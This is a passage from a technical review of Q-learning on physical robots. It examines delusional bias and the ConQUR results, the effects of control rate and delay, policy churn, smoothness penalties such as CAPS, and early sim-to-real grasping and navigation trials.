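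Su and colleagues first added the penalty to DQN and double DQN on 19 Atari games, with five values of λ. They report that, with the best λ for each game, the penalty improved DQN in all but three games and double DQN in all but two. However, their table of scores shows that DQN did worse with the penalty in four games.

Choosing the best of five settings favours the penalty, however. Even if λ made no difference, the best of five scores would beat a single unpenalised score in five games out of six, or about 16 of 19. In the table, it does so in 15 games for DQN and 17 for double DQN. With λ fixed at 0.5, the penalty improved each algorithm in 11 of 19 games. Chance alone would produce at least 11 improvements about a third of the time.

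These counts don't measure the size of the changes, some of which are large. In Zaxxon, the best λ raised DQN's score from 5,533 to 10,520 and double DQN's from 7,786 to 10,333. In Seaquest, double DQN's score fell from 12,063 to 7,970. The penalty may well matter in some games, but the win counts do not establish a general benefit.

Su and colleagues point out that double DQN may be more exposed to inconsistent actions than DQN. DQN chooses next actions with an older copy of the network, so they all come from one policy until that copy is updated. Double DQN chooses them with the network being trained, which changes at every training step. Double DQN is meant to reduce overestimation, but it could therefore make delusional bias worse.

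The full ConQUR method adds a search over several networks. At intervals, each promising network splits into four copies, and the program samples different next actions for each copy's backups, favoring those with high Q-values. It keeps 16 copies in training, so committing early to the wrong actions does not harm all of them.

For the test on 59 games, Su and colleagues started from DQNs that other researchers had trained on 200 million frames. They froze all but the last layer and retrained it on 4 million more frames. Scores rose by an average of 189% over the pre-trained networks, and only six games showed no improvement. The average depends heavily on a few games. In Venture, the score rose to about 35 times its former value, which accounts for almost a third of the 189%.

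Much of this gain could come from the extra training, or from having 16 attempts. Su and colleagues therefore trained a stronger baseline of 16 ordinary DQNs from the same starting point, with the same amount of data and no penalty. Against this baseline, the results with λ = 10 were much closer:

| Change in score against the 16-network baseline | Games |
|---|---|
| Gain of at least 10% | 16 |
| Gain of 1–10% | 19 |
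| Within 1% either way | 16 |
| Decline of more than 1% | 8 |

The average gain over this baseline was 24.5%. In Air Raid, the pre-trained network scored 6,917, the baseline 9,656 and ConQUR 10,613, so ordinary retraining accounted for about three quarters of ConQUR's improvement over the pre-trained network. In Elevator Action, the pre-trained network scored 0, and the baseline beat ConQUR by 28.67 to 24.67.

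### Delusion or regularisation

Su and colleagues treat the gains as strong evidence that the original networks were affected by delusional bias. Their best argument is that ConQUR used a frozen network and could not learn new features, so any improvement had to come from better use of the old ones.

This rules out better features as the explanation for the higher scores, but it leaves others open. The full method differs from the 16-network baseline in its branching, its sampled actions and its penalty, and any of these could have raised the scores. The penalty acts as a regulariser, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, which means it restrains how the network fits the data. It discourages changes of the greedy action whether or not the earlier choices conflicted, so it could help simply by reducing policy churn. It would discourage these changes even in a lookup table, which can express every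 policy and therefore cannot suffer from this form of delusional bias.

The penalty can also be low without the network being consistent, because it is zero in any state where all actions have the same Q-value. A strong penalty may therefore shrink the differences between Q-values, and on a robot, errors easily reverse small differences. Su and colleagues found that performance in Atlantis got steadily worse as λ increased, while in Alien it improved up to λ = 10 and then declined. Both patterns are compatible with either explanation.

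Delusion could be checked more directly in the experiments where only the last layer changes. Because that layer is linear, a program can test whether it can express a combination of actions by solving a set of linear inequalities. Counting how often the baseline's backups relied on incompatible actions, and checking whether the games where this happened most also gained most from ConQUR, would give better evidence about delusion than the scores do. Su and colleagues report no such count.

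### Similar failures with other causes

A program can settle on a bad policy without any delusional backup. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, study what happens when a program estimates values for its current policy, makes the policy greedy on those estimates, and repeats. (Greedification is the second of these steps.)

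In their worst case, a robot comes to a fork. The left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, for a total of 0, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The value function always assigns the same value to the start of the left path and the end of the right path, and likewise to the start of the right path and the end of the left. If the robot goes right, it learns that the end of the right path is worth 3 and the start is worth 2. The start of the left path then also gets a value of 3, so the robot switches to the left. There it learns that the start is worth 0 and the end −1, so the start of the right path also gets a value of −1. The robot keeps going left for a total reward of 0, although its value function could represent the better policy of going right.

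This happens even if the program learns from complete measured returns and never uses a backup. Young and Sutton consider it closely related to delusional bias because in both cases fitting the values of some actions disturbs the values of others.

Their experiments with neural networks suggest that network size matters. DQNs with four hidden units eventually performed well on a similar version of the fork. With two hidden units, 23 of the 30 runs settled on the inferior path. In the other seven, the two actions ended up with similar values and the policy kept switching between them.

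Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks do not remove delusional bias, because a network of any fixed size cannot express some combinations of actions. But those combinations only do harm if a task's backups rely on them, which becomes less likely as the network grows. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a network that plays it can have more than a million weights and occupy over 4,000 kilobytes. They expect more realistic environments to exceed the capacity of the networks that act in them. If so, full-sized networks may suffer less from delusional bias on Atari than on a robot. Retraining only the last layer, as ConQUR does, greatly reduces the set of policies the network can express.

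Q-learning can settle on a stable but wrong solution even when the Q-function can represent the correct values exactly. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) construct a task with two states, two actions and two weights in which Q-learning has two stable solutions if it mostly follows the greedy policy during training. When 500 runs started from a point midway between the solutions, about half reached each one. Starting from one of the states, the policy from the correct solution has a discounted cost of 2.92, compared with 6.56 for the policy from the other solution (lower is better).

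Purely random actions during training would remove the wrong solution in this example, but in other cases they leave Q-learning with no solution. Mehta and Meyn therefore recommend running the training several times, measuring how well each policy performs, and keeping the best. Each measurement takes hardware time on a robot.

### What this suggests for a physical robot

No published experiment on a physical robot appears to isolate delusional bias, so the predictions below are inferred from the small examples and the Atari results.

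A robot with delusional bias would probably learn a compromise policy that is repeatable and mediocre, and more data of the same kind would not improve it. As in state 4 of the main example, it might omit an easy and valuable last step. For instance, it might not close the gripper once the object is between the fingers, even though its network could express a policy that does. The cause would be a conflict with the values of actions elsewhere in the task, so inspecting the failed step alone would not reveal it.

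The robot's Q-values might also stay well above the rewards it earns, as when the Q-function trained in reverse order predicted 2 and the policy earned 0. Such a gap doesn't prove delusional bias, because overestimation and extrapolation error can also make predictions too high. Delusional bias can also produce a poor policy whose predicted value is nearly right. At the compromise in the same example, the Q-function predicts 0.279 and the policy earns 0.3.

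These predictions apply best to robots whose learning algorithm maximises a Q-function directly, as QT-Opt does. In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, the backup uses an action from the actor, which the current policy can therefore take. Su and colleagues say that delusion may not arise in policy-gradient methods and policy iteration, though they do not discuss DDPG, TD3 or SAC. The problem that Young and Sutton describe does affect some actor-critic methods.

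Small networks are at greater risk of delusional bias. A NIPS referee suggested that policy-consistent backups would suit cheap embedded hardware, where designers can use heavy computation during training but need a very simple policy afterwards. The bias can also come from a limit outside the network, for example if a backup relies on an action that a safety filter would block.

### A hardware experiment that could isolate it

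An experiment would have to separate the effects of delusional bias from those of overestimation, regularisation and a network that is too small. The following design could do this with a small wheeled robot that chooses among three steering actions on a course with several junctions. An overhead camera would measure the reward, and the robot would drive itself back to the start after each run.

The experimenters would record 20,000 transitions with random steering, which takes just under three hours at two decisions a second. Every Q-function would learn from this same fixed data set, so the training states would not shift with the policy. Such shifts are part of the problem in the examples of Young and Sutton and of Mehta and Meyn. Every run would use double Q-learning to limit overestimation.

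The four networks would have 2, 8, 64 and 512 hidden units, and a lookup table over the robot's position and heading, which can express every policy, would serve as a control. Each of the five would be trained in three ways: without a penalty, with the consistency penalty, and with a control penalty that discourages changes in the Q-values of all actions equally. If the control penalty helps as much as the consistency penalty, the benefit probably comes from ordinary regularisation.

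Five training runs for each combination and 20 test drives for each trained policy give 100 drives per combination. The whole experiment needs 1,500 drives, or 12.5 hours at 30 seconds each. A difference between success rates of 30% and 50% would be about three standard errors, as long as the five training runs produce similar policies.

Direct policy search would provide a benchmark for Q-learning. It would use the same networks and still take the highest-scoring action, but adjust the weights only according to the reward measured on the robot. Its result estimates the reward of the best policy the networks can express, the equivalent of 0.5 in the four-state example. Since the search can also get stuck, it should start from several sets of weights, including those that Q-learning found. It needs extra robot time, so the comparison would not show which method uses data more efficiently.

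The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of poor performance | Q-learning against direct search, small network | Effect of a larger network | Effect of the consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional bias | Search does better | Difference narrows | Helps small networks, not the table |
| Network too small | Both do poorly | Both improve | Little or none |
| Overestimation | Search does better | Difference may persist, even with the table | No more than the control penalty |
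| Lack of regularisation | Search may do better | Difference may persist or grow | Helps at all sizes, as does the control penalty |
| Delay or sensor noise | Both do poorly | Little improvement | Little or none |

Several causes may act at once, so the experimenters should also check directly whether backups rely on incompatible actions. They could freeze all but the last layer of each network and retrain that layer. For a sample of backups, they would then test whether a single setting of the last-layer weights could make the recorded action and the later actions used to compute its value all greedy. If incompatible actions are common in the small networks, become rarer as the networks grow, and occur mainly where the consistency penalty raises the robot's reward, delusional bias would be the most likely explanation.

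## Laboratory experiments on timing, delay and jerky motion

A Q-function can rank actions correctly and still control a robot poorly if the robot selects actions too often, acts on old images or changes its commands abruptly. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in simulation. The clearest hardware measurements come from grasping arms and a quadrotor.

### Why Q-learning degrades at high control rates

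Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, found that standard methods built on Q-functions often perform worse at higher decision rates, even though more frequent decisions should let a robot correct its mistakes sooner. At a higher rate, each action lasts for less time and has less effect on the total reward. If the corridor robot steers the wrong way at half a metre per second, it travels 5 cm before its next decision at ten decisions a second, but only 2.5 mm at 200.

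Their proof makes this exact. Let δt be the time between decisions, r the reward per second and γ the discount factor per second. One action changes the state by about F(s, a) δt, where F is the rate of change under that action. For small δt, this gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ ]

V(s) is the value of the state under the current policy, and ∇V(s) is its slope, or how much the value changes as the state changes. The action appears only in the bracketed terms, which are all multiplied by δt. As δt approaches zero, the Q-values of all actions therefore approach V(s), and in the limit they contain no information about which action is best.

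Suppose the action gap is 0.02 at ten decisions a second. At 200 decisions a second, each action lasts a twentieth as long, so the gap is 0.001. A network whose Q-values are off by up to 0.005 always picks the best action at the lower rate, because its error is less than half the gap. At the higher rate, its error can be ten times half the gap, so it may pick a worse action.

The last column of this table shows how often the network would choose wrongly between two actions if its errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005:

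| Decisions per second | Action gap | Largest safe error | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 44% |

Each wrong choice loses less reward at the higher rate, but the robot makes many more of them. It loses roughly 0.0005 of reward per second at ten decisions a second and 0.09 at 200. These figures overstate the loss for a real network, because errors that both actions share cancel out. However, a network's errors are usually similar in neighbouring states, so the robot may hold the same wrong action for many decisions in a row.

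Other training settings also depend on the control rate. A discount factor of 0.99 per decision makes a robot look about 100 decisions ahead, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second but half a second at 200. Tallec and colleagues therefore fixed the discount per second. They also proved that the learning rate must shrink in proportion to the time step δt. If it shrinks faster, the weights stay near their starting values, and if it shrinks more slowly, they can grow without limit in a very short time.

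ε-greedy exploration stops working too. At 200 decisions a second, a random steering command lasts 5 milliseconds, and the commands around it largely cancel its effect. Tallec and colleagues prove that in the limit the robot follows a single predictable path, an average of its greedy and random motions. Their replacement is noise that drifts gradually, so that the robot leans towards one action for long enough to find out what it does. In their experiments the noise stayed correlated for roughly 0.13 seconds, whatever the control rate.

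### Learning the advantage separately

Tallec and colleagues' remedy is Deep Advantage Updating, which trains one network to estimate V(s) and another to estimate the advantage, defined as Q(s, a) minus V(s), all divided by δt. Leemon Baird had proposed the idea in the 1990s, before deep networks. Dividing by δt keeps the gap between the actions' advantages from shrinking as decisions become more frequent. In the example above, the gap is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 at ten decisions a second and 0.001/0.005 = 0.2 at 200. The policy picks the action with the highest advantage, so it never has to find a difference of 0.001 between two large numbers.

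They tested the method on five simulated tasks, with five training runs per setting. It performed reasonably at every control rate on a swinging pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". DDPG, the actor-critic method they compared it with, got worse at higher rates on the ant and on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. DDPG's results on the pendulum became more erratic as training went on.

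The evidence for policies that maximise Q directly is weaker. DQN was tested only on Cartpole, the one task with discrete actions, and noise hid any clear pattern in the results. Most of the decision rates tested were also higher than those at which robots usually run a Q-network. The ant and Half-Cheetah tests covered 20 to 500 decisions a second, and the others started at 100.

Deep Advantage Updating was not clearly independent of the control rate on Half-Cheetah. Tallec and colleagues suggest this is because the simulated robot can settle into quite different ways of moving, such as sliding along on its head or back. The proof assumes that value changes smoothly with the state, but value can jump at the boundary between two ways of moving. A robot about to clip a trolley is at a similar boundary, so one short action there can still matter a great deal.

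The replay buffer held a million transitions at every control rate, which is 2.8 hours of experience at 100 decisions a second but only 8 minutes at 2,000. Raising a robot's control rate without enlarging the buffer therefore shortens the period of experience from which the robot learns.

Random disturbances cause a further problem. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied methods that learn the whole probability distribution of an action's future reward instead of only its average. They proved that the distributions for different actions, like the averages, become indistinguishable at high control rates, but more slowly. The difference between two averages shrinks in proportion to δt, the time between decisions, while the difference between two distributions can shrink in proportion to the square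 root of δt. Going from ten to 200 decisions a second would then reduce the difference between averages by a factor of 20 and the difference between distributions by a factor of about 4.5.

No single rescaling therefore preserves both the difference between the averages and the random spread around them. Dividing by δt, as Deep Advantage Updating does, preserves the difference but makes the spread 4.5 times larger in this example. Dividing by the square root of δt preserves the spread but shrinks the difference by a factor of 4.5.

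Wiltzer and colleagues compared the two in simulated option trading, with ten training runs on each of ten stock-price models. The square-root version did best at all but the two lowest frequencies, and Deep Advantage Updating was less consistent. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for robots. It could matter for a robot on rough ground, where random bumps affect the reward more than any single command does.

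An engineer can avoid much of the problem by having the Q-network select actions less often. If the robot holds each action for 0.1 seconds while a separate controller runs the motors at a higher rate, the gap in the example returns to 0.02, but the robot can take up to 0.1 seconds longer to respond to anything unexpected.

### Policy churn while the network is learning

Small action gaps also make the greedy action unstable during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the greedy actions of Atari-playing networks before and after a single training update. On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger network with a memory. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

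Most of these changes in the greedy action do not seem to improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. At a rate of 10% of states per update, the greedy action in each state would change about a million times on average over a DQN's ten million updates.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It continued both when they fixed the training data and when they replaced the backup targets with complete measured returns. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function on top of fixed features. They concluded that the most likely cause is the combination of deep networks and noisy updates, in which a correction for a few states also shifts the values of many others. Small action gaps contribute, since a training method that widens them reduced churn substantially.

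On a robot that learns as it moves, churn could appear as jitter. If the network made ten updates a second and each had a 9% chance of changing the greedy action, as in Atari, the greedy action for an unchanging camera image would switch about once a second. Many of these switches would be between actions of nearly equal value, so they might reduce reward only slightly but still shake the machine and wear its gears. No one appears to have measured this on hardware.

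Eliminating churn entirely could slow learning, because churn makes the program try different actions. Schaul and colleagues found that Double DQN performed well in many games without ε-greedy exploration as long as churn remained, but performance often collapsed when they removed both. Exploration needs far less churn than training produces, however. When they let the program act with a separate copy of the network, refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. At ten updates a second, a robot using this method would keep the same policy for 100 seconds at a time.

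*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) added a penalty to reduce churn directly. At each update, the program draws a second batch of past experience and penalises the squared difference between the current network's Q-values on that batch and those of the network one update earlier. In actor-critic methods, a similar penalty can hold the actor's outputs steady. Tang and Berseth argue that this matters because a shift in the critic's values changes what the actor learns, and the changed actor then alters the critic's next targets.

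The penalty reduced the changes in Q-values and the number of switched greedy actions, and it improved Double DQN's scores in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. For TD3 and SAC, steadying the actor often helped, while steadying the critic helped only slightly. Results on recorded data were mixed. In one maze task, the average score rose from 54 to 72 with the critic penalty and to 63 with the actor penalty. In another, the actor penalty lowered the average from 30 to 27. The scores without the penalty came from a public benchmark, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for part of these changes. All of the tasks were simulated.

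Tang and Berseth's penalty helped even though it doesn't depend on whether a combination of actions is expressible. This makes it more plausible that some of ConQUR's gains also came from steadier training.

Freezing the weights ends churn. A frozen network gives the same Q-values whenever it receives the same input, so its greedy action changes only when the input does. If two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a flicker of light or a rounding difference in a joint reading can be enough to switch between them. Policies that search over random candidates, as QT-Opt does, are an exception, because two searches of the same image can draw different candidates and return slightly different gripper movements.

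### When the robot moves while the network computes

A frozen network still acts on old information. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a sequence of actions and sends one every 20 milliseconds. The first action relies on an observation that is 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on until the next sequence is ready. A robot can therefore receive 50 commands a second and still respond slowly.

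Delay can make a robot repeatedly overshoot even when each command is correct for the camera image it was based on. Suppose a robot steers towards the centre of its lane at 0.5 metres per second and reverses its steering whenever it sees that it has crossed the centre. If each command takes effect 0.2 seconds late, the robot travels 10 cm past the centre before it turns back, and then does the same on the other side. Each full cycle takes 0.8 seconds, four times the delay.

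The simplest solution is to stop the robot while the network computes. Roboticists call this blocking control. The original QT-Opt arms used it, slowing to a halt before the camera recorded the next state. Blocking makes the hardware behave more like a simulator that freezes between decisions, but it takes time, produces visible pauses, and cannot work for a task such as catching a ball.

In *Thinking While Moving*, Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020) changed the Q-function so that the arm could keep moving. Besides the camera image, the Q-function receives the previous action and the time needed to capture the image and choose the next action. These inputs help because the image alone doesn't show how far the next movement has to go. Suppose the image shows the gripper 5 cm to the left of an object. If the arm is moving right at 20 cm per second and the next action starts 0.1 seconds later,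 the gripper will be 3 cm away by then. If the arm is at rest, the gripper will still be 5 cm away.

Xiao and colleagues adapted the backup to match. If computing takes time t and each action lasts for time H, the new target is

r(s, a₋₁) + γ^(t/H) max Q(s⁺, a, a₊₁)

Here a₋₁ is the action still running, a is the one just chosen and a₊₁ is the one after it. The robot is in state s⁺ when a begins, and the maximum is over a₊₁. The target thus credits the reward earned during the computing time to the action running then. If computing takes 0.1 seconds and an action lasts 0.5, the exponent is 0.2. Xiao and colleagues prove that the new backup is still a contraction, meaning that each exact backup brings any two Q-functions closer together. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on this property. The target applies only when computing takes no longer than one action, since otherwise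 several earlier actions would still be waiting to run.

Synced's *Google Brain's DRL Helps Robots 'Think While Moving'* (2020) reports that the moving arm acted 31.3% faster than a blocking one in simulated grasping. Xiao and colleagues report that the moving arm acted 49% faster in tests on real robots, with a success rate they describe as comparable. Synced adds that its movements were smoother.

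This is strong evidence that a physical robot running a policy built on a Q-function can compute while it moves, and that doing so removes hesitation. It is weaker evidence of how much delay harms an ordinary Q-function, because the blocking arm avoided delay by waiting. Measuring that harm would require running the same moving arm with and without the extra inputs.

Newer robots have the same problem on a larger scale. Many use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. They mostly learn by imitating demonstrations and have no Q-function, so they are relevant here only for their timing. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that one computation takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while joint motors need a new target at least 50 times a second. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that delays of 100 milliseconds or more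 are typical even for a relatively small model with a wired connection.

Designers usually fill the time the model spends computing by having it output a chunk of several future actions. The robot then ignores new images until the chunk ends or the next one replaces it, and it may jerk where two chunks don't match. In real-time chunking, the model keeps the actions that will run while it computes and plans the rest to follow on from them. Physical Intelligence found that this maintained the robot's work rate with up to 200 milliseconds of added delay, while a robot that waited for each computation slowed down greatly.

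Another method predicts where the robot will be when the next action starts. One such system calculates this position from movements already scheduled, much as Xiao and colleagues' Q-function can infer it from the previous action. MIT News reports that the system doubled the speed of tasks like picking and placing objects. According to Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast*, the researchers used two robot platforms and ran 20 trials per method.

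Training on the robot can add its own delay. *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots* (Yuan, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, addresses a problem with most available programs, which alternate between acting and learning. Unlike a simulator, which waits during each update, a real robot keeps moving. If an update took 300 milliseconds on a robot that should decide ten times a second, the robot would miss three decisions. Running the learning in a separate process avoids this if the computer can handle both processes.

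### Jerky and saturated commands

A trained policy can respond on time and still send jerky commands. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues report that learned controllers often send rapidly oscillating commands, which waste power and wear out parts. They introduced a training penalty called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which cut power consumption by almost 80% on a real quadrotor.

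CAPS subtracts two terms from the quantity that the policy network tries to maximise:

J − λ_T D(π(s), π(s₊₁)) − λ_S D(π(s), π(s′))

J is the ordinary objective, π(s) is the network's action in state s, and D measures the distance between two actions. The first penalty compares the actions in consecutive states. The second compares the action in s with the action in a slightly altered state s′, so it discourages the network from reacting to sensor noise. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each penalty.

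Higher penalty weights favour smoother motion, but if they are too high, the robot will be slow to swerve when it needs to. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 and changes its command by 0.8 per step on average, while another earns 9.95 and changes it by 0.1. With λ_T = 0.1 and no second penalty, the first scores 9.92 and the second 9.94, so training favours the smoother one.

Other groups have adopted CAPS. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) notes that CAPS originally worked with a drone's motion sensors, and studies smoothness in a small racing car that steers from images. *Deep deterministic policy gradient with symmetric data augmentation* (2024) uses CAPS in an actor-critic controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, where the actor maximises the critic's Q-value minus the two CAPS penalties.

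CAPS trains a policy network, so it cannot be used with a policy that maximises Q directly. Such a policy can instead keep its current action unless another has a Q-value higher by some margin. This suppresses jitter, but it cannot restore the correct ranking of actions when errors in the Q-values have obscured it. In the earlier example at 200 decisions a second, errors of up to 0.005 can make the worse action look better by as much as 0.009. A margin large enough to block every such false switch would also block a correct switch worth 0.001.

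Smoothing the commands after the policy has chosen them is another option, but it adds delay. At 50 commands a second, averaging the last five delays the robot's response to a steady change by about 40 milliseconds.

Some robots send saturated commands, which are at the limit of what the motors accept. These commands can be optimal for the task as the designer specified it. In the formula for Q at the start of this section, suppose that the change of state F is proportional to a motor command u between −1 and 1, and that the reward ignores effort. The part of Q that depends on the command is then proportional to g·u, where g is the value gained per unit of command. The best command is 1 when g is positive and −1 when g is negative, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

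When the Q-value is linear in the motor command u, with slope g, choosing the command that maximizes it is very sensitive to small errors in g. If noise changes g from 0.01 to −0.01, the motor goes from full power in one direction to full power in the other. Subtracting an effort cost of 0.5u² from the reward moves the best command to u = g, so the same noise changes the command only from 0.01 to −0.01. With an effort cost, saturated commands are more likely to indicate an error in the Q-function, for example at extreme commands that are rare in the training data.

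### Reading a robot's movements

The same visible fault can have several causes, and an engineer can separate many of them with a few simple tests. Freezing the network is the best first step because it rules out churn and delays from learning. Replaying one recorded input then shows whether the policy is steady when its input stays the same. The log should contain every action's Q-value and the time of each image, since a video of the robot shows neither.

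In the table, "measured" means experimenters observed the effect, or changed its cause and recorded the result. "Inferred" means the link follows from the mathematics or from results in other settings. Loops need particular care because some are useful, as when a QT-Opt arm retries a failed grasp.

| Visible sign | Possible cause | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Small action gaps at a high control rate | Hold each action for longer; jitter should decrease | Lower reward measured in simulation; jitter inferred |
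| Jitter | Policy churn | Freeze the network; jitter should stop | Churn measured in Atari; effect on a robot inferred |
| Jitter | Policy too sensitive to sensor noise | Replay one recorded input to the frozen network; its action should stay constant | Benefit of smoothing measured on a quadrotor; role of noise inferred |
| Jitter | Random search for the best action | Replay one input with a fixed random seed; variation should stop | Inferred |
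| Hesitation | Robot waits for the network | Compare the pauses with the computing times | Faster motion without waiting measured on real arms |
| Hesitation | Learning updates delay decisions | Switch off learning; pauses should stop | Inferred |
| Hesitation | Nearly tied actions cancel each other | Look for alternating commands with almost equal Q-values | Inferred |
| Saturated commands | Reward ignores effort | Retrain with an effort cost; commands should become moderate | Inferred |
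| Saturated commands | Extrapolation error at extreme commands | Compare predicted and measured reward for full and half commands | Inferred |
| Repeated loops | Delay | Add a known delay; the weave should become wider and slower | Inferred |
| Repeated loops | Wrong ranking in several states | Stop the robot before each decision; the loop should remain | Inferred |
| Confident wrong moves | Overestimation or extrapolation error | Make the robot take the rejected action and compare the measured rewards with the Q-values | Overestimation measured in simulation; effect on a robot inferred |
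| Confident wrong moves | Delusional bias | Retrain with a larger network on the same data; the error should become rarer | Inferred |
| Confident wrong moves | Old observation | Stop the robot before each decision; the error should disappear | Inferred |

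## Trials of simulator-trained Q-functions on real robots

A Q-function can work almost perfectly in a simulator and still fail on a robot. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018) describes a grasping policy that picked up an object in 99% of simulated attempts but 21% of real ones. Hardware trials measure this sim-to-real gap, and a few also identify its cause.

### Four mismatches in one grasp

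A simulator can differ from a robot in four ways. The camera image may look different (observation), objects may respond differently to the same movement (dynamics), the motors may carry out the same command differently (action), or the training reward may not match what the robot's owner wants (reward).

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cube that lies 2 cm to the right of its gripper. At each step the gripper can move 2 cm left or right, or close. Closing ends the attempt, with a reward of 1 if the gripper closes on the cube and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 0.9, moving left 0.73 and closing 0. Once the cube is between the fingers, closing is worth 1. The arm can also lower the gripper first for a firmer hold, but this is worth 0.9 because it takes an extra step.

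| Mismatch | What differs on the robot | Simulator-trained Q-values | True values on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A shadow makes the cube look as if it were already between the fingers | Close 1, right 0.81 | Close 0, right 0.9 |
| Dynamics | The cube slips out of 30% of quick grasps | Close 1, lower first 0.9 | Close 0.7, lower first 0.9 |
| Action | Each sideways command moves the gripper 4 cm | Right 0.9 | Right 0 |
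| Reward | A quick grasp dents the cube, which the owner values at only 0.8 | Close 1, lower first 0.9 | Close 0.8, lower first 0.9 |

With an observation mismatch, the learned Q-values are still correct but the network applies them to the wrong state, so an engineer can fix the policy by correcting its input. The other three mismatches make the Q-values wrong, and backups carry the errors to earlier states. For example, if the cube slips, the network predicts a return of 0.9 when the gripper is one move away, but the robot averages only 0.63 from there.

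The action mismatch causes the most trouble in this example. The gripper jumps back and forth between 2 cm left of the cube and 2 cm right of it, and no ranking of the available commands would help. Mathematically, the mismatch is another error in the dynamics, so the simulation lemma covers it. Engineers treat it separately because they can measure how a robot responds to each command, as Silveira and colleagues did with Spot.

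### Early trials, 2015 to 2020

In *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control* (2015), Zhang, Leitner and colleagues trained a DQN to move a robot arm to a target using only images. Their simulator drew one arm of a Baxter robot in 2D, with three moving joints. At each step the network could turn one joint by 0.02 radians in either direction or hold it still. They trained five networks for 160 hours each, adding more random variation to the simulator each time.

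The researchers chose a network trained with noisy images for the robot. In simulation, it came within 16 cm of the target in about half of 200 attempts. On the real Baxter, it never reached the target in an unreported number of attempts, no matter how they adjusted the camera and cropped its images. They then kept the real arm but replaced the camera images with ones the simulator drew from the arm's measured joint angles. The success rate returned to its simulated level, so the failure came from the camera images rather than the arm's movements.

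The same network had already done poorly in simulation, succeeding in only 8% of attempts when the arm's starting pose and its position in the image also varied. Networks trained with more variation handled it better but did worse under simple conditions. In the simplest setting, the network trained with the most variation succeeded in 13% of attempts, compared with 51% for a network trained only for that setting.

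In *3D Simulation for Robot Arm Control with Deep Q-Learning*, James and Johns (2016) tried a harder task, in which an arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube. Their DQN chose among 14 actions, which turned one of six joints by one degree in either direction or opened or closed the gripper. A network trained from a single starting position succeeded in 56% of 50 simulated attempts from that position, but in only 2% when the cube and joints started elsewhere. Training with varied starting positions raised the success rate from those other positions to 52%.

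For the real arm, James and Johns trained a new network in a simulator that they had built to look more like the actual scene. Without further training, the real gripper moved straight towards the cube but then stayed nearby and rarely closed. When the arm started with the cube already in its grasp, it lifted the cube. They report no success rate for the real arm. They suggest that opening and closing the gripper may leave less room for error than moving it. Delusional bias could also leave a gripper open next to an object, but it would do so in the simulator as well, so a fault that appears only on the real arm points to a mismatch between the simulator and the real arm.

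The Baxter group next split its network in two. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2016), in *Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, trained one network to estimate five numbers from the image, namely the three joint angles and the target's two coordinates. A second network turned these numbers into Q-values for nine actions. This made it possible to test seeing and acting separately, with 20 real attempts for each version:

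| Version on the real arm | Median distance from target |
|---|---|
| Q-network with measured positions instead of images | 3.2 cm |
| Vision network trained only on simulated images | 41.8 cm |
| Vision network retrained with 1,418 real images added | 4.6 cm |
| Both networks then tuned together | 3.7 cm |

The Q-network needed no correction for the real arm's dynamics, at least for slow movements through empty space. Both versions with the retrained vision network succeeded in all 20 attempts, with success defined as staying within 16 cm of the target for four steps. Labeling the real images took little effort, because the arm's sensors supplied the joint angles and a program drew the target into each image.

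In *From Video Game to Real Robot*, Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues (2020) trained a DQN in the 1993 video game Doom to walk to a red pillar in an empty room, using four actions: forward, backward, turn left and turn right. They then transferred the network to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a different set of commands. The game's Q-values did not apply to these commands, so the researchers replaced the network's output layer and trained the new one on the robot, keeping the earlier layers frozen.

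There were two training runs on the robot, each lasting up to 20,000 steps, or four to five hours. The best network from the first run reached the pillar in 80% of attempts and took 50 steps on average, because it repeatedly reversed away from the goal. The best network from the second run succeeded every time and took 16 steps. In a simulated version of the test, the network also learned to reach the pillar without one or two of its original actions, unless one of these was "forward". Without that action it failed because it had no memory and so could not reverse towards a pillar that was out of view.

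### Randomising the simulator

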